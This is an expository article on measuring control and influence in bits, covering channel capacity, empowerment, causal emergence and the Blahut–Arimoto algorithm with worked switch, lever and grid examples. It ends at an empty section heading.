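# Measuring control and influence in bits: how the measures work and what they miss

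## What it means to measure control in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, uses units called bits to measure how much knowing one thing reveals about another, and how much information a telephone line or radio link can carry. Researchers in artificial life, robotics and AI safety have used the same mathematics to measure control, meaning how much a person, animal or machine can affect its surroundings or has affected them.

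Measuring control in bits is appealing because it puts different kinds of control on a common scale. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), observed that more sugar around a bacterium, higher rank in a group of chimpanzees and more money in a bank account all give their owner more options. They looked for one quantity that would cover all of these cases without specifying what the options are for. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, have a more political use in mind. They want a formal measure of power to help people recognise an AI system that is amassing power, and notice if they are losing their own through many small transfers.

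Several different quantities are measured in bits, and writers call more than one of them "control". To tell them apart, we need a few definitions, most of which go back to a 1948 paper.

### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* credits the word to J. W. Tukey and explains the logarithm behind it using relays, the electrical switches in a telephone exchange. Adding one relay to a group doubles the number of states the group can be in, which adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. A row of n two-way switches has 2^n settings, and specifying one of them takes n bits.

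Entropy extends this to possibilities that are not equally likely. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, which is lower because most of its tosses are unsurprising. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits. With n possible values, the entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ n bits.

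A toss of a biased coin can hold less than half a bit. Shannon illustrated fractional bits with a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. A code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter over a long text, while a code that gives every letter the same length needs 2.

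### A switch and a lamp

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about another, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. For example, if a person turns on a lamp's switch with probability 1/2 each evening, someone who cannot see the switch has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the lamp is on. Seeing the switch removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the switch and the lamp is 1 bit.

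If the contact works loose, so that the lamp ends up in the wrong state on one evening in ten, the remaining uncertainty is that of the biased coin, 0.469 bits. The mutual information falls to 0.531 bits, not to the 0.9 that people tend to expect. Shannon explained the difference with the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. Its rate is 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If half the digits arrived wrong, subtracting the errors would still give 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do just as well by ignoring the line and tossing a coin.

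Mutual information depends on the person's habits as well as on the wiring. Repair the contact, and let the person turn the lamp on nine evenings in ten: the lamp now follows the switch perfectly, yet the mutual information is only 0.469 bits, since the switch itself hardly varies. To get a number that belongs to the wiring alone, one takes the best case over all habits. That is the channel capacity,

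C = max I(X; Y), over all choices of p(x).

The reliable switch has a capacity of 1 bit, regardless of who uses it or how. The loose switch has a capacity of 0.531 bits, which a person reaches by using both positions equally often. Shannon also distinguished capacity from actual use when he described a teletype machine with 32 symbols, each representing five bits. At n symbols a second, the machine has a capacity of 5n bits a second, but whether it reaches that rate depends on what people send through it.

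One more measure is needed, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which gives the distance in bits of a distribution P from a reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

If the loose switch is up as often as it is down, the lamp is on half the time. When the switch is up, the lamp is on 90% of the time. The divergence of 90/10 from 50/50 is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or 0.531 bits. The down position gives the same figure, so the average over the two positions is also 0.531 bits, which is again the mutual information. The two are equal because the mutual information between actions and results is the average divergence of each action's distribution of results from the overall distribution, which is how Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) write it in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*.

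KL divergence is only loosely a distance, because its value depends on which distribution is the reference. Swapping the two distributions in the example gives 0.737 bits. The divergence is infinite if an outcome that can occur has zero probability under the reference. It also doesn't distinguish better from worse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the two-outcome version to compare how often people attain the goal they pursue with how often a goal would come about by chance. If the chance rate is one in four, the divergence is positive both for a person who always succeeds (2 bits) and for a person who always fails (0.415 bits).

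### What Shannon proved

So far capacity is only the largest value of a formula. Shannon's coding theorem connects it to what a sender and a receiver can do.

Shannon showed that if a source produces no more bits per second than a noisy line's capacity, C, some code makes errors as rare as one likes. Repeating each message more and more often also makes errors rarer, but it drives the transmission rate towards zero. If the source exceeds the capacity, no such code exists, and the receiver is left with uncertainty at least equal to the excess. In another form of the theorem, the number of messages a receiver can reliably tell apart after a time T grows roughly as 2^(CT), whatever standard of reliability one sets short of perfection.

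In the proof, Shannon assigned messages at random to long sequences of signals, showed that the error rate averaged over all such assignments becomes tiny as the sequences get longer, and concluded that at least one assignment must do as well as the average. This shows that a good code exists without constructing one. For one artificial case, he gave an ideal code, which he credited to R. Hamming. In that case, binary digits are sent in blocks of seven, and the noise either leaves a block unchanged or flips exactly one digit, with all eight possibilities equally likely. Four digits carry the message and three are checks, computed so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the wrong digit. The receiver flips that digit back, so the line runs without error at its capacity of 4/7 of a bit per digit.

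All of this depends on the sender and receiver agreeing on the code beforehand, and on the receiver waiting for a whole block before deciding what the message was. Good codes generally need long blocks and therefore long delays.

### When the sender is an actor

Klyubin and colleagues applied the mathematics of channel capacity to an actor, treating its sequence of actions as the signal sent and the later state of its own sensors as the signal received. They called the capacity of this channel empowerment.

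Capacity is a better measure of control than plain mutual information, because mutual information is symmetric. Observing the lamp gives exactly as much information about the switch as observing the switch gives about the lamp. Suppose a light sensor turns a lamp on at dusk, and a resident also flips a disconnected switch beside it at dusk. A log of many random moments, half by day and half by night, would give close to 1 bit of mutual information between switch and lamp, even though the resident has no control over the lamp. Capacity presupposes someone who can set the input at will. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore defines the channel by intervention: someone sets the action and observes what follows, which rules out a common cause such as dusk.

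The capacity formula still applies when an actor and its environment replace the sender and receiver, but the coding theorem mostly does not. The theorem assumes that the channel is used many times and that the receiver knows the code, whereas a surgeon performs a given operation once and the patient's body has no codebook. How much this matters depends on the noise. It doesn't matter when every action has one certain result, because the actor can then bring about any achievable result on the first attempt. In that case, Salge and colleagues show that capacity is the logarithm of the number of different results the actor can bring about.

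Noise makes the number harder to interpret. Over 1,000 evenings, someone could use the loose switch to send about 531 yes-or-no messages, nearly free of error, to a neighbour who kept a record of the lamp and knew the code. But the code doesn't help someone who wants to read in bed tonight, because the switch still fails one time in ten. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment informally as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states an actor can bring about. For the loose switch that number is 2^0.531, or about 1.44, which can't be a literal count of the outcomes someone can choose from.

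Actions with nearly equal capacities can also give quite different kinds of control. A perfect two-way switch has a capacity of 1 bit. A four-way dial that lands on the chosen setting 81 percent of the time, and otherwise on one of the other three at random, has a capacity of 0.997 bits by Shannon's formula for symmetric channels. The dial is more useful to someone who wants one particular result out of four and can tolerate occasional misses, but the switch is better if errors are unacceptable. For a single noisy action, it therefore helps to report the chance of getting the intended outcome alongside the capacity.

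### Four switches that stay off

"Bits of control" can mean three different quantities. The first is the logarithm of the number of outcomes an actor could choose among, which generalises to channel capacity when there is noise between actions and outcomes. The second is how much information the actor's actions passed to outcomes, given how the actor actually behaved. The third is how narrow a target the actor hit, usually measured by optimization power, which is minus the logarithm of the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

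A person has four working switches, each wired to its own lamp, and leaves all of them off every night. The person could choose any of 16 patterns of light, so the capacity is 4 bits. The person's actions never vary, so they pass 0 bits of information to the lamps. The narrowness of the target is undefined because nobody has said what the person wants.

Suppose the person wants complete darkness, and we treat the 16 patterns as equally likely. Only one pattern is that good, so the dark room scores 4 bits. If the person wants at most one lamp lit, five patterns qualify and the score drops to 1.68 bits. If the person wants some light to read by, all 16 patterns are at least as good as the dark room, and the score is 0. The score also depends on our choice to treat the patterns as equally likely. If we instead assume that lamps stay dark when nobody touches them, the dark room scores 0 bits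 for all three goals.

The second quantity is 0 even though, in ordinary speech, a person who keeps the room dark does determine that it is dark. Similarly, in Shannon's theory, the output of a machine that computes the digits of π has zero entropy. Nobody needs a channel to send it, because a second machine at the far end could compute the same digits. In the same way, a neighbour who knows the person's habit learns nothing from the dark window. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the realised quantity measures the variation in actions that reaches the outcome, not the actions themselves. Someone who pursues a known goal in a fixed way therefore scores 0, however effective they are.

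The score also depends on whom it averages over. Suppose each of 16 tenants sets their favourite pattern of lamps every night, and no two share a favourite. Measured alone, each tenant passes 0 bits to the lamps, because their choice never varies. But if a tenant is picked at random and we don't know which, the switches pass the full 4 bits.

Capacity can also go unused because the options on offer don't help the actor reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a robot's policy leaves a person free to flip any one of seven toggles, or none, at each of three steps. Eight options give 3 bits per step, so the person has 9 bits of capacity. But the policy also blocks every move towards the four goals the person might have. A person who keeps trying to reach one of those goals never touches the toggles, so their actions pass 0 bits of information to the outcome.

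### What one more bit adds

Each additional bit doubles the number of distinguishable outcomes. Adding a fifth switch takes the person from 16 patterns to 32, and from 4 bits to 5. Doubling the number of bits squares the number of outcomes, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes the person from 16 patterns to 256. "Twice as much control" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the bits or the outcomes doubled.

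Because bits are logarithmic, the control held by independent actors adds up. If two people in separate rooms each have four switches, they can produce 16 × 16 = 256 joint patterns, which is 4 + 4 = 8 bits. But the logarithm can also hide how serious a loss is. An actor who goes from a million possible outcomes to half a million loses 1 bit, and so does an actor who goes from two outcomes to one and no longer has a choice.

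One bit of control can have a large or small effect on the world. A switch for a porch light and a valve for a town's water supply each have a capacity of 1 bit if both work reliably and have two positions. Shannon left such differences out on purpose. He wrote that what a message means is irrelevant to the engineering problem, which is only to reproduce at one point the message selected at another.

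## Choosing the actor, the outcome and the time span

The figure of 1 bit for a working light switch depends on choices we did not state. We treated one person as the actor, gave them two actions, looked at the lamp once, and assumed nobody else touched the switch. Changing any of these can change the number, even if the wiring stays the same.

### The actor and everyone else

A measurement needs a boundary between the actor and its surroundings, and that boundary can often sensibly go in more than one place. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person wielding it, depending on the activity. They argue that every measurement of agency, meaning a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, depends on such choices.

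Suppose the person can hold the stick in eight positions, only one of which presses a button that lights the lamp. Suppose also that everything outside the actor counts as an outcome. If the actor is the person alone, the stick's eight positions are outcomes and the capacity is 3 bits. If the actor includes the stick, only the lamp is outside and the capacity is 1 bit.

The analyst also has to choose which actions to count and, for plans of several steps, whether the actor fixes the whole sequence in advance or can adjust it after seeing how the early steps turn out. Most of the calculations that Salge and colleagues reviewed assume a fixed sequence. This is easier to compute, but letting the actor adjust can raise the result.

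What the actor knows at the start also matters. For example, suppose a lamp has a push button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. A person who can see the lamp has 1 bit. A person in the next room who thinks the lamp is equally likely to be on or off has 0 bits, because the odds stay even whether or not they press the button.

Other people can lower the figure just as a wiring fault can. Suppose a hall lamp has a switch at each end of the hall, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. Ana uses one switch and Ben uses the other. If Ben leaves his alone, Ana has 1 bit. If he flips it after her one evening in ten, she has 0.531 bits, the same as with the loose contact. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to flip it, or always turns the lamp off after her, she has 0 bits.

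Ben also has 1 bit if Ana leaves her switch alone. But together they have only 1 bit, because there is only one lamp. When actors share an outcome, we can't add up figures that each assume the other actors do nothing.

### The outcome and how finely to divide it

In the earlier example of one person and one switch, suppose the lamp is off and the person can flip the switch at most once in the next hour. Checking the lamp only at the end of the hour distinguishes two outcomes, which gives 1 bit. A camera that takes a picture every quarter of an hour can distinguish five histories, which gives 2.32 bits. A camera that records the minute of the change can distinguish 61, one for each minute and one for no change, which gives 5.93 bits. If the person can instead set the switch every minute, there are 2^60 possible patterns, which gives 60 bits.

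The figure can also rise without any change in timing if the positions of air molecules count as outcomes, because a quick hand stirs the air differently from a slow one. Suppose there are 2^40 (about a trillion) ways of moving a hand to the switch, half of which leave the switch up and half down. If each way leaves the air in an arrangement that could in principle be told apart from all the others, the capacity is 40 bits, only 1 of which can be read from the lamp. In practice nobody can tell the arrangements apart, so nobody can use the other 39 bits.

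Those extra bits also depend on counting each hand movement as a separate action. If the only actions are "up" and "down", the capacity can't exceed 1 bit, however finely we describe the air. In general, the capacity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions or outcomes, whichever is smaller.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrated the same difficulty with the example of turning a page. Using the left or right hand gives the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling of the moving hand counts too. A neurosurgeon might also notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, though the patient may never suspect it. To avoid such questions, the researchers measured empowerment at the actor's own sensors.

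The choice of sensor can change the figure considerably. In Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a simulated agent on an unlimited grid can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring cells at each step. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits of control over its position. If the agent can push a nearby box and the sensor also reports the box's position, the figure rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end up in the same cell with the box in different places. If the sensor doesn't report the box's position, the figure is 5.93 bits again, even though the agent can still push the box.

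A sensor also sets an upper limit on the number of bits. In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent a sensor with 16 possible readings that showed the rough direction of a signal. An agent that started 20 cells from the source had only 2.81 bits after four steps, because it couldn't travel far enough to change the direction by much. When they let it jump farther, it reached 4 bits, the most that 16 readings allow.

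Counting only what the actor perceives makes sense for a robot working out its own options, but it is a poor way to judge a factory owner's effect on a river the owner never visits. In that case, the outcome should be something the people downstream can observe.

### Why merging outcomes never adds capacity

The examples with the camera and the air all follow from one theorem. Suppose someone works out a broad outcome Z from a detailed outcome Y, without any further look at the action A. The data-processing inequality states that

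I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; Y).

To see why, write the information that A shares with Y and Z together in two ways:

I(A; Y) + I(A; Z|Y) = I(A; Z) + I(A; Y|Z).

The term I(A; Z|Y) is zero, because Z tells nothing new to someone who already knows Y. This leaves

I(A; Z) = I(A; Y) − I(A; Y|Z).

The last term is the information about the action that disappears in the merging, and it can't be negative.

The inequality holds for every way of choosing actions, including the best one, so merging outcomes can't raise capacity, and describing them in finer detail can't lower it. Finer detail may also leave capacity unchanged. For example, recording the colour of the next passing car along with the state of the lamp gives many more outcomes, but the capacity is still 1 bit. The colour doesn't raise it because the person at the switch has no effect on the traffic, and doesn't lower it because anyone reading the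 outcome can ignore the colour.

The same reasoning applies to actions. Someone who can choose only "up", and leaves the exact hand movement to chance, has no more capacity than someone who can choose the exact movement.

An analyst can often make an actor look more powerful just by dividing the outcomes more finely, so a comparison between two actors is fair only if both are measured over the same outcomes at the same level of detail.

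### Hoel's argument for broader descriptions

In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) argued that a broad description of a system can be more informative about causes than a complete one, which he called causal emergence. This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because Hoel was measuring a different quantity, called effective information. To compute it, one sets the system to each of its states equally often, records the state that follows each time, and calculates the mutual information between the starting states and the states that follow.

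In *a primer on causal emergence*, on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel describes a lamp that is always off when its switch is down and flickers off 20 percent of the time when the switch is up. Using both positions equally often gives 0.61 bits of effective information. Putting the switch up about 44 percent of the time gives the capacity, which is slightly higher at 0.618 bits.

The difference is larger in an eight-state system that Hoel uses to introduce causal emergence. From any of the first seven states, the system moves to one of those seven at random. From the eighth, it always returns to the eighth. Setting the system to each of the eight states equally often gives 0.54 bits. If we merge the first seven states into one, the system has two states, each of which always leads back to itself. Setting it to each of those two equally often gives 1 bit.

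The gain comes from using the eighth state half the time after the merging, instead of one time in eight before it. The capacity is 1 bit under both descriptions, because someone working with all eight states can also choose the eighth half the time.

Hoel drew the connection with channel capacity himself. He defined a system's causal capacity as the highest effective information that any permitted description of it gives, and noted that this can't exceed the channel capacity. In another of his examples, six of eight states lead to a random state and the other two always lead back to themselves. The effective information is 0.63 bits with all eight states, and 1 bit if the model leaves out the six noisy ones. But the channel capacity of the full system is 1.25 bits, so an actor who could use all eight states would have more control than the smaller model allows.

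In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain is a matter of normalization, because Hoel uses one distribution for the detailed states and an incompatible one for the merged states. If the seven merged states keep their original combined probability of 7/8, the broad description also gives 0.54 bits. With matching distributions, the detailed state always provides at least as much information about the future as the broad state, since anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the broad one.

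On The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel replied that matching the distributions would make the effect of a light switch depend on the atoms that make up its "up" and "down" positions. He accepted that it was still reasonable to ask whether effective information is the best measure of causation. He has a point about testing, since people try both positions of a switch without counting atoms. But this doesn't show that the two positions offer more control than the detailed states that make them up.

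Effective information can even rank two descriptions of a system in the wrong order when it is used to measure control. Consider a system with three states. State 1 leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. State 2 has a 40 percent chance of leading to state 1, a 40 percent chance of leading to state 2, and a 20 percent chance of leading to state 3. State 3 always leads back to itself. The effective information is 0.730 bits with three separate states and 0.758 bits if we merge states 1 and 2, so the broader description looks better.

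An actor who can choose the exact state has a capacity of 1 bit, because choosing between states 1 and 3 always gives different results. If the actor can choose only between the merged state and state 3, choosing the merged state gives state 1 or state 2 at random, and one time in ten it leads to state 3. The capacity then falls to 0.763 bits. Merging raises the effective information but reduces the actor's control by almost a quarter of a bit.

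Supporters of causal emergence have changed the theory in response to such problems. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later versions also require the broad states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that the effect appears with several other measures of causation, though not in the overall mutual information under the natural distribution of states. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel acknowledged the criticism of uniform interventions and based a new version on sufficiency (how likely the effect is given the cause) and necessity (how unlikely the effect is without that cause). But he still gives every state at a given scale equal weight, so Aaronson's objection to comparing scales seems to apply to the new version too.

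Broad descriptions are still useful. The first seven states in Hoel's eight-state example all have the same effects, so merging them simplifies the model without reducing its capacity. In practice, an analyst can keep merging states until the capacity starts to fall, then decide whether the distinctions that further merging would remove matter for the question.

### How long to wait

The time span, or horizon, consists of how long the actor keeps acting and how long after the last action someone measures the outcome.

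An agent with more time to act can usually reach more places. On the open grid, Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells within reach after n steps as 2n² + 2n + 1, which is 5 cells (2.32 bits) after one step, 61 cells (5.93 bits) after five and 221 cells (7.79 bits) after ten. The figure can't fall as n grows, because the agent can always use an extra step to stay where it is. In a maze of 100 cells, the best-placed agent has 2.32 bits after one step, 5.52 after five and 6.41 after ten. It can't have more than 6.64 bits, however many steps it takes, because the maze has only 100 cells.

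More time after the action tends to lower the figure. Suppose a person sets a lamp and leaves, and each hour afterward there is a 10 percent chance that someone else flips it. The person's capacity over the lamp is 0.531 bits after one hour, 0.320 after two, 0.079 after five and 0.008 after ten. The data-processing inequality applies again here. The lamp's state each hour depends on its state an hour earlier and on what other people do, so the information about the original action can only shrink or stay the same.

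That rule applies to the complete state of the world after the actor has finished. If we measure influence over only one part of the world, the figure can be low at first and rise later. A person who programs a timer on Monday to control whether a lamp lights on Friday has 0 bits of influence over the lamp on Thursday and 1 bit on Friday. Someone who measured only up to Thursday would miss this influence.

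A longer horizon can also show that an actor's options are about to disappear. To represent a predator, Klyubin and colleagues suggest assuming that every action has the same effect once the agent is dead. If an animal can run in any direction but a predator is certain to catch it within ten steps, the animal would have several bits at two steps and 0 bits at ten. Neither number describes the animal's situation by itself, so it is better to report the figure at several horizons.

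### What to report with a figure

Anyone who reports an amount of control in bits should state:

- who or what the actor is, including which tools, machines and other people count as part of it;
- which actions are available, and whether the actor can adjust a plan along the way;
- the starting state, and how much of it the actor knows;
- which outcome the figure refers to, and who can observe it;
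- which outcomes count as the same;
- how long the actor acts, and how long after the last action someone reads the outcome;
- what other people and machines do in the meantime;
- how often the actor takes each action: whatever gives the highest figure (capacity), all equally often (effective information), or as often as the actor really does;
- the baseline, if the figure is a score for reaching a goal.

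## Computing how much an actor could control

After choosing the actor, the outcome and the time span, an analyst can draw up a table of every action the actor could take and how likely each outcome would then be. The analyst then finds the capacity by searching for the probabilities of choosing each action that make the actions and outcomes share the most information. For a small system, this can be done by hand or with a few lines of code. Large systems need estimates, some of which can be badly wrong.

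### Empowerment over several steps

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment for sequences of actions. Write Aⁿ for n actions in a row and S for what the actor's sensor reads just after the last one. The n-step empowerment is

E = max I(Aⁿ; S), over all choices of p(aⁿ),

or, written out,

E = max Σ p(aⁿ) p(s|aⁿ) log₂ [p(s|aⁿ) / p(s)],

where the sum covers every sequence and every reading, and p(s) is the overall probability of reading s. The formula treats a whole sequence as one signal, so an actor with five moves has 25 signals over two steps and 3,125 over five.

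The researchers wanted a score that an animal or a robot could use to decide which situations to prefer. Natural selection adapts a species mainly through deaths, which they thought were too sparse a signal to shape behaviour for every situation. Bodies have general mechanisms for keeping variables such as temperature or blood sugar steady, but the variables that matter differ between species.

The researchers summarised their idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They drew on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive places in terms of what they can do there, and on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players realised that having more legal moves is usually an advantage. Channel capacity is a finer measure than a count of moves because it accounts for different moves that have the same result and for single moves that can have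 several.

The claim about animals was a hypothesis, and eight years later Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet given a conclusive argument for it.

### The first experiments

Klyubin and colleagues first used empowerment to guide simulated evolution. Their agent lived on an unlimited grid with a signal source at the centre, and could stay put or move one cell at each step. Its sensor compared the signal in up to 20 nearby cells and identified the one with the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm rearranged the sensor's cells to raise the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a tiny penalty for each cell.

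For an agent starting at the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits, which is log₂ 20, the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps, or 5.36 bits, so the sensor limited the result. For an agent starting 20 cells east and 20 north, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits. The evolved sensors indicated roughly where the agent was when it was near the source, and the direction of the source when it was farther away. Nobody had programmed the algorithm to produce either kind of reading.

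The researchers used the 16-reading sensor described earlier and let the moves evolve instead. Four moves were enough for the full 4 bits near the source, and repeated runs produced different sets of moves that did equally well. These experiments show that empowerment can guide the design of a body, but not that natural selection favours it, because the researchers made empowerment the goal.

Klyubin and colleagues found that, in their maze of 100 cells, the cells with the highest ten-step empowerment also tended to have the shortest average distance to all the others. A calculation that covers only a few steps can therefore identify cells that are central to the whole maze. Salge and colleagues warn that this can't hold in general, because something just beyond those steps may completely change the result.

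### When every action has one certain result

Without noise, someone who knows the action sequence also knows the result, so H(S|Aⁿ) = 0 and the mutual information is simply H(S). Entropy is highest when all the possible results are equally likely. The capacity is therefore

E = log₂ (number of states the actor can reach),

which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates as a lemma for any system with separate states and no randomness.

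On the open grid, the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps: its own, the four beside it, the four diagonal ones and the four that lie two cells away in a straight line. That gives log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In the corner of a large walled room, it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits.

Even here, the search over action probabilities affects the result. Of the 25 two-step sequences on the open grid, five end where they began and only one ends two cells to the north. An agent that used all 25 equally often would pass 3.54 bits, below the capacity of 3.70. In the corner, where moves into a wall have no effect, 11 of the 25 sequences end where they began, and equal use passes only 2.11 bits. The agent could reach capacity by picking one sequence for each reachable cell and using those equally often.

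One can do this calculation without listing the sequences by starting with the agent's own cell, adding every cell one move away, and repeating for each further step. Ten steps on the open grid allow 9,765,625 sequences but lead to only 221 cells.

The calculation is just as easy with obstacles. If an immovable box stands next to the agent, the number of cells the agent can reach in five steps drops from 61 to 58. It loses the cell under the box and the two farthest cells directly behind it, because walking round the box takes two extra steps. Log₂ 58 is 5.86 bits, the lowest value that Klyubin and colleagues reported for that case.

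### Levers that do not always work

Counting outcomes no longer works when there is noise. Suppose an actor has two levers, each of which gives the other's result 10 percent of the time. As with the loose light switch, the capacity is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The actor reaches this capacity by using both levers equally often, because they are equally reliable.

Now suppose there is only one lever. It moves half the time when someone pulls it, and never otherwise. Let q be the probability that the actor pulls it. The lever then moves with probability q/2. If the actor leaves it alone, the result is certain, and if the actor pulls it, the result is as uncertain as a coin toss. So

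I = H(q/2) − q,

where H(q/2) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q/2. Pulling half the time gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The maximum comes at q = 0.4, which gives 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. It pays to pull less than half the time because pulling is the less reliable signal.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With hundreds of actions, nobody wants to solve for the best probabilities by hand. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It begins with a guess about how often the actor takes each action, usually all equally often, and then repeats these steps:

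1. Work out the overall distribution of results under the current guess.
2. For each action, compute d, the KL divergence of that action's results from the overall distribution.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d.
4. Divide all the probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

Actions whose results stand out from the rest get used more, and the others get used less. The mutual information is the average of the d values, weighted by the current probabilities.

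For the single lever, start with q = 0.5. The lever moves 25 percent of the time overall. Pulling makes it move 50 percent of the time, so

d(pull) = 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.75) = 0.208.

Leaving it alone makes it stay still for certain, so d(leave) = log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415. Multiplying 0.5 by 2^0.208 gives 0.577, and multiplying 0.5 by 2^0.415 gives 0.667. After rescaling, the new probability of pulling is 0.577/1.244 = 0.464. Further rounds go like this:

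| Updates so far | Probability of pulling | d(pull) | d(leave) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.289 | 0.345 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

In the limit, both actions have the same d, and further updates change nothing.

Jung and colleagues stop the algorithm when the mutual information hardly changes between rounds. A stricter test uses the fact that the capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the largest d. After three updates, the capacity is between 0.321 and 0.345 bits. The upper limit holds because, whatever the actor's habits, the average divergence of its results from their own overall distribution is no greater than their average divergence from any other reference. If that reference is the current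 overall distribution, the second average can't exceed the largest d.

The calculation can fail if the first guess gives an action a probability of zero. Each step multiplies the previous probability, so it stays at zero, as Salge and colleagues point out. Someone who started the lever calculation at q = 0 would get 0 bits no matter how many steps they ran.

Skipping the search and assuming that the actor takes every action equally often can greatly underestimate its control. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. Equal use gives about 0.08 bits, but the agent can reliably choose either state, so the correct value is 1 bit.

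The problem can also grow with the horizon. In another example from the paper, the agent starts in a state where it can produce two distinct results, but most long sequences of actions end in a trap. If the agent uses all sequences equally often, the effective number of results falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, whereas it stays at 2 with the best probabilities.

Jung and colleagues also applied the measure to a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 cells. The taxi can drive in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off, and one move in five goes in a random direction. Its three-step empowerment ranges from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. Empowerment is lower in the corners than in the centre, and it rises near a waiting passenger because picking someone up is another way to change the situation.

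### Actors that can react

These calculations all assume the actor commits to a whole sequence of actions before it starts. Engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the actor can look at each result before choosing the next action.

Suppose a button switches a lamp between on and off, but works only half the time. The lamp starts off, and the actor has several chances to press. If the actor can't see the lamp, pressing once leaves it on half the time, and so does pressing twice or ten times, since each further press may undo the last. The capacity is 0.322 bits, the same as for the lever, however many presses the actor has.

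An actor who can see the lamp does much better with the same button. It presses until the lamp comes on and then stops if it wants light, and never presses if it wants darkness. With two chances to press, it can light the lamp 75 percent of the time, which gives a capacity of 0.558 bits. The capacity rises to 0.900 bits with five chances and 0.994 bits with ten.

If every action has one certain result and the actor knows the starting state, it can predict everything it would see. Looking between actions therefore doesn't increase how much it could control, and the grid calculations are correct both for actors that look and for actors that don't.

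In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra found that feedback made a large difference, although Salge and colleagues had expected in 2013 that it would make little difference in most settings. They trained agents on grids where random pushes knocked them off course. On a grid of four rooms, an agent with 25 steps could reach about 46 distinguishable states (5.5 bits) if it watched where it was going, but only about 5 (2.2 bits) if it didn't. Both figures are estimates from trained agents, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the agent that watched did better in all seven comparisons across five grids.

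A second experiment shows that the shortcut can even rank two places in the wrong order. Gregor and colleagues built an open square with cells in a chessboard pattern, next to a narrow corridor. On one colour of cell only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other choice sends the agent to a trap. Because moves sometimes fail, an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which colour it is on. Exact calculations for fixed sequences of one to six moves gave the square low empowerment, and the figure fell as the sequences got longer. An agent that relied on these calculations would stay in the corridor, even though an agent that looks can cross the square safely and has more places to go there than in the corridor.

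Calculations with feedback take more computation, because the analyst must search over rules for reacting. In the lamp example with five chances, there are 32 fixed sequences, but 512 rules for choosing whether to press at each step based on whether the lamp is lit. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) reduces the work with a recursion that computes the figure for each state from the figures for the states that can follow it. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Philippe Capdepuy's version of empowerment for actors with feedback replaces mutual information with directed information, which separates an actor's effect on its surroundings from their effect on it.

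Definitions now commonly include feedback. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on everything that has happened so far, and count the whole course of events as the outcome. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) gives the agent a set of skills, each a rule for reacting, and measures how much a later state reveals about which skill the agent was using. For the lamp, "light it" and "keep it dark" would be two skills.

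### Too many sequences to list

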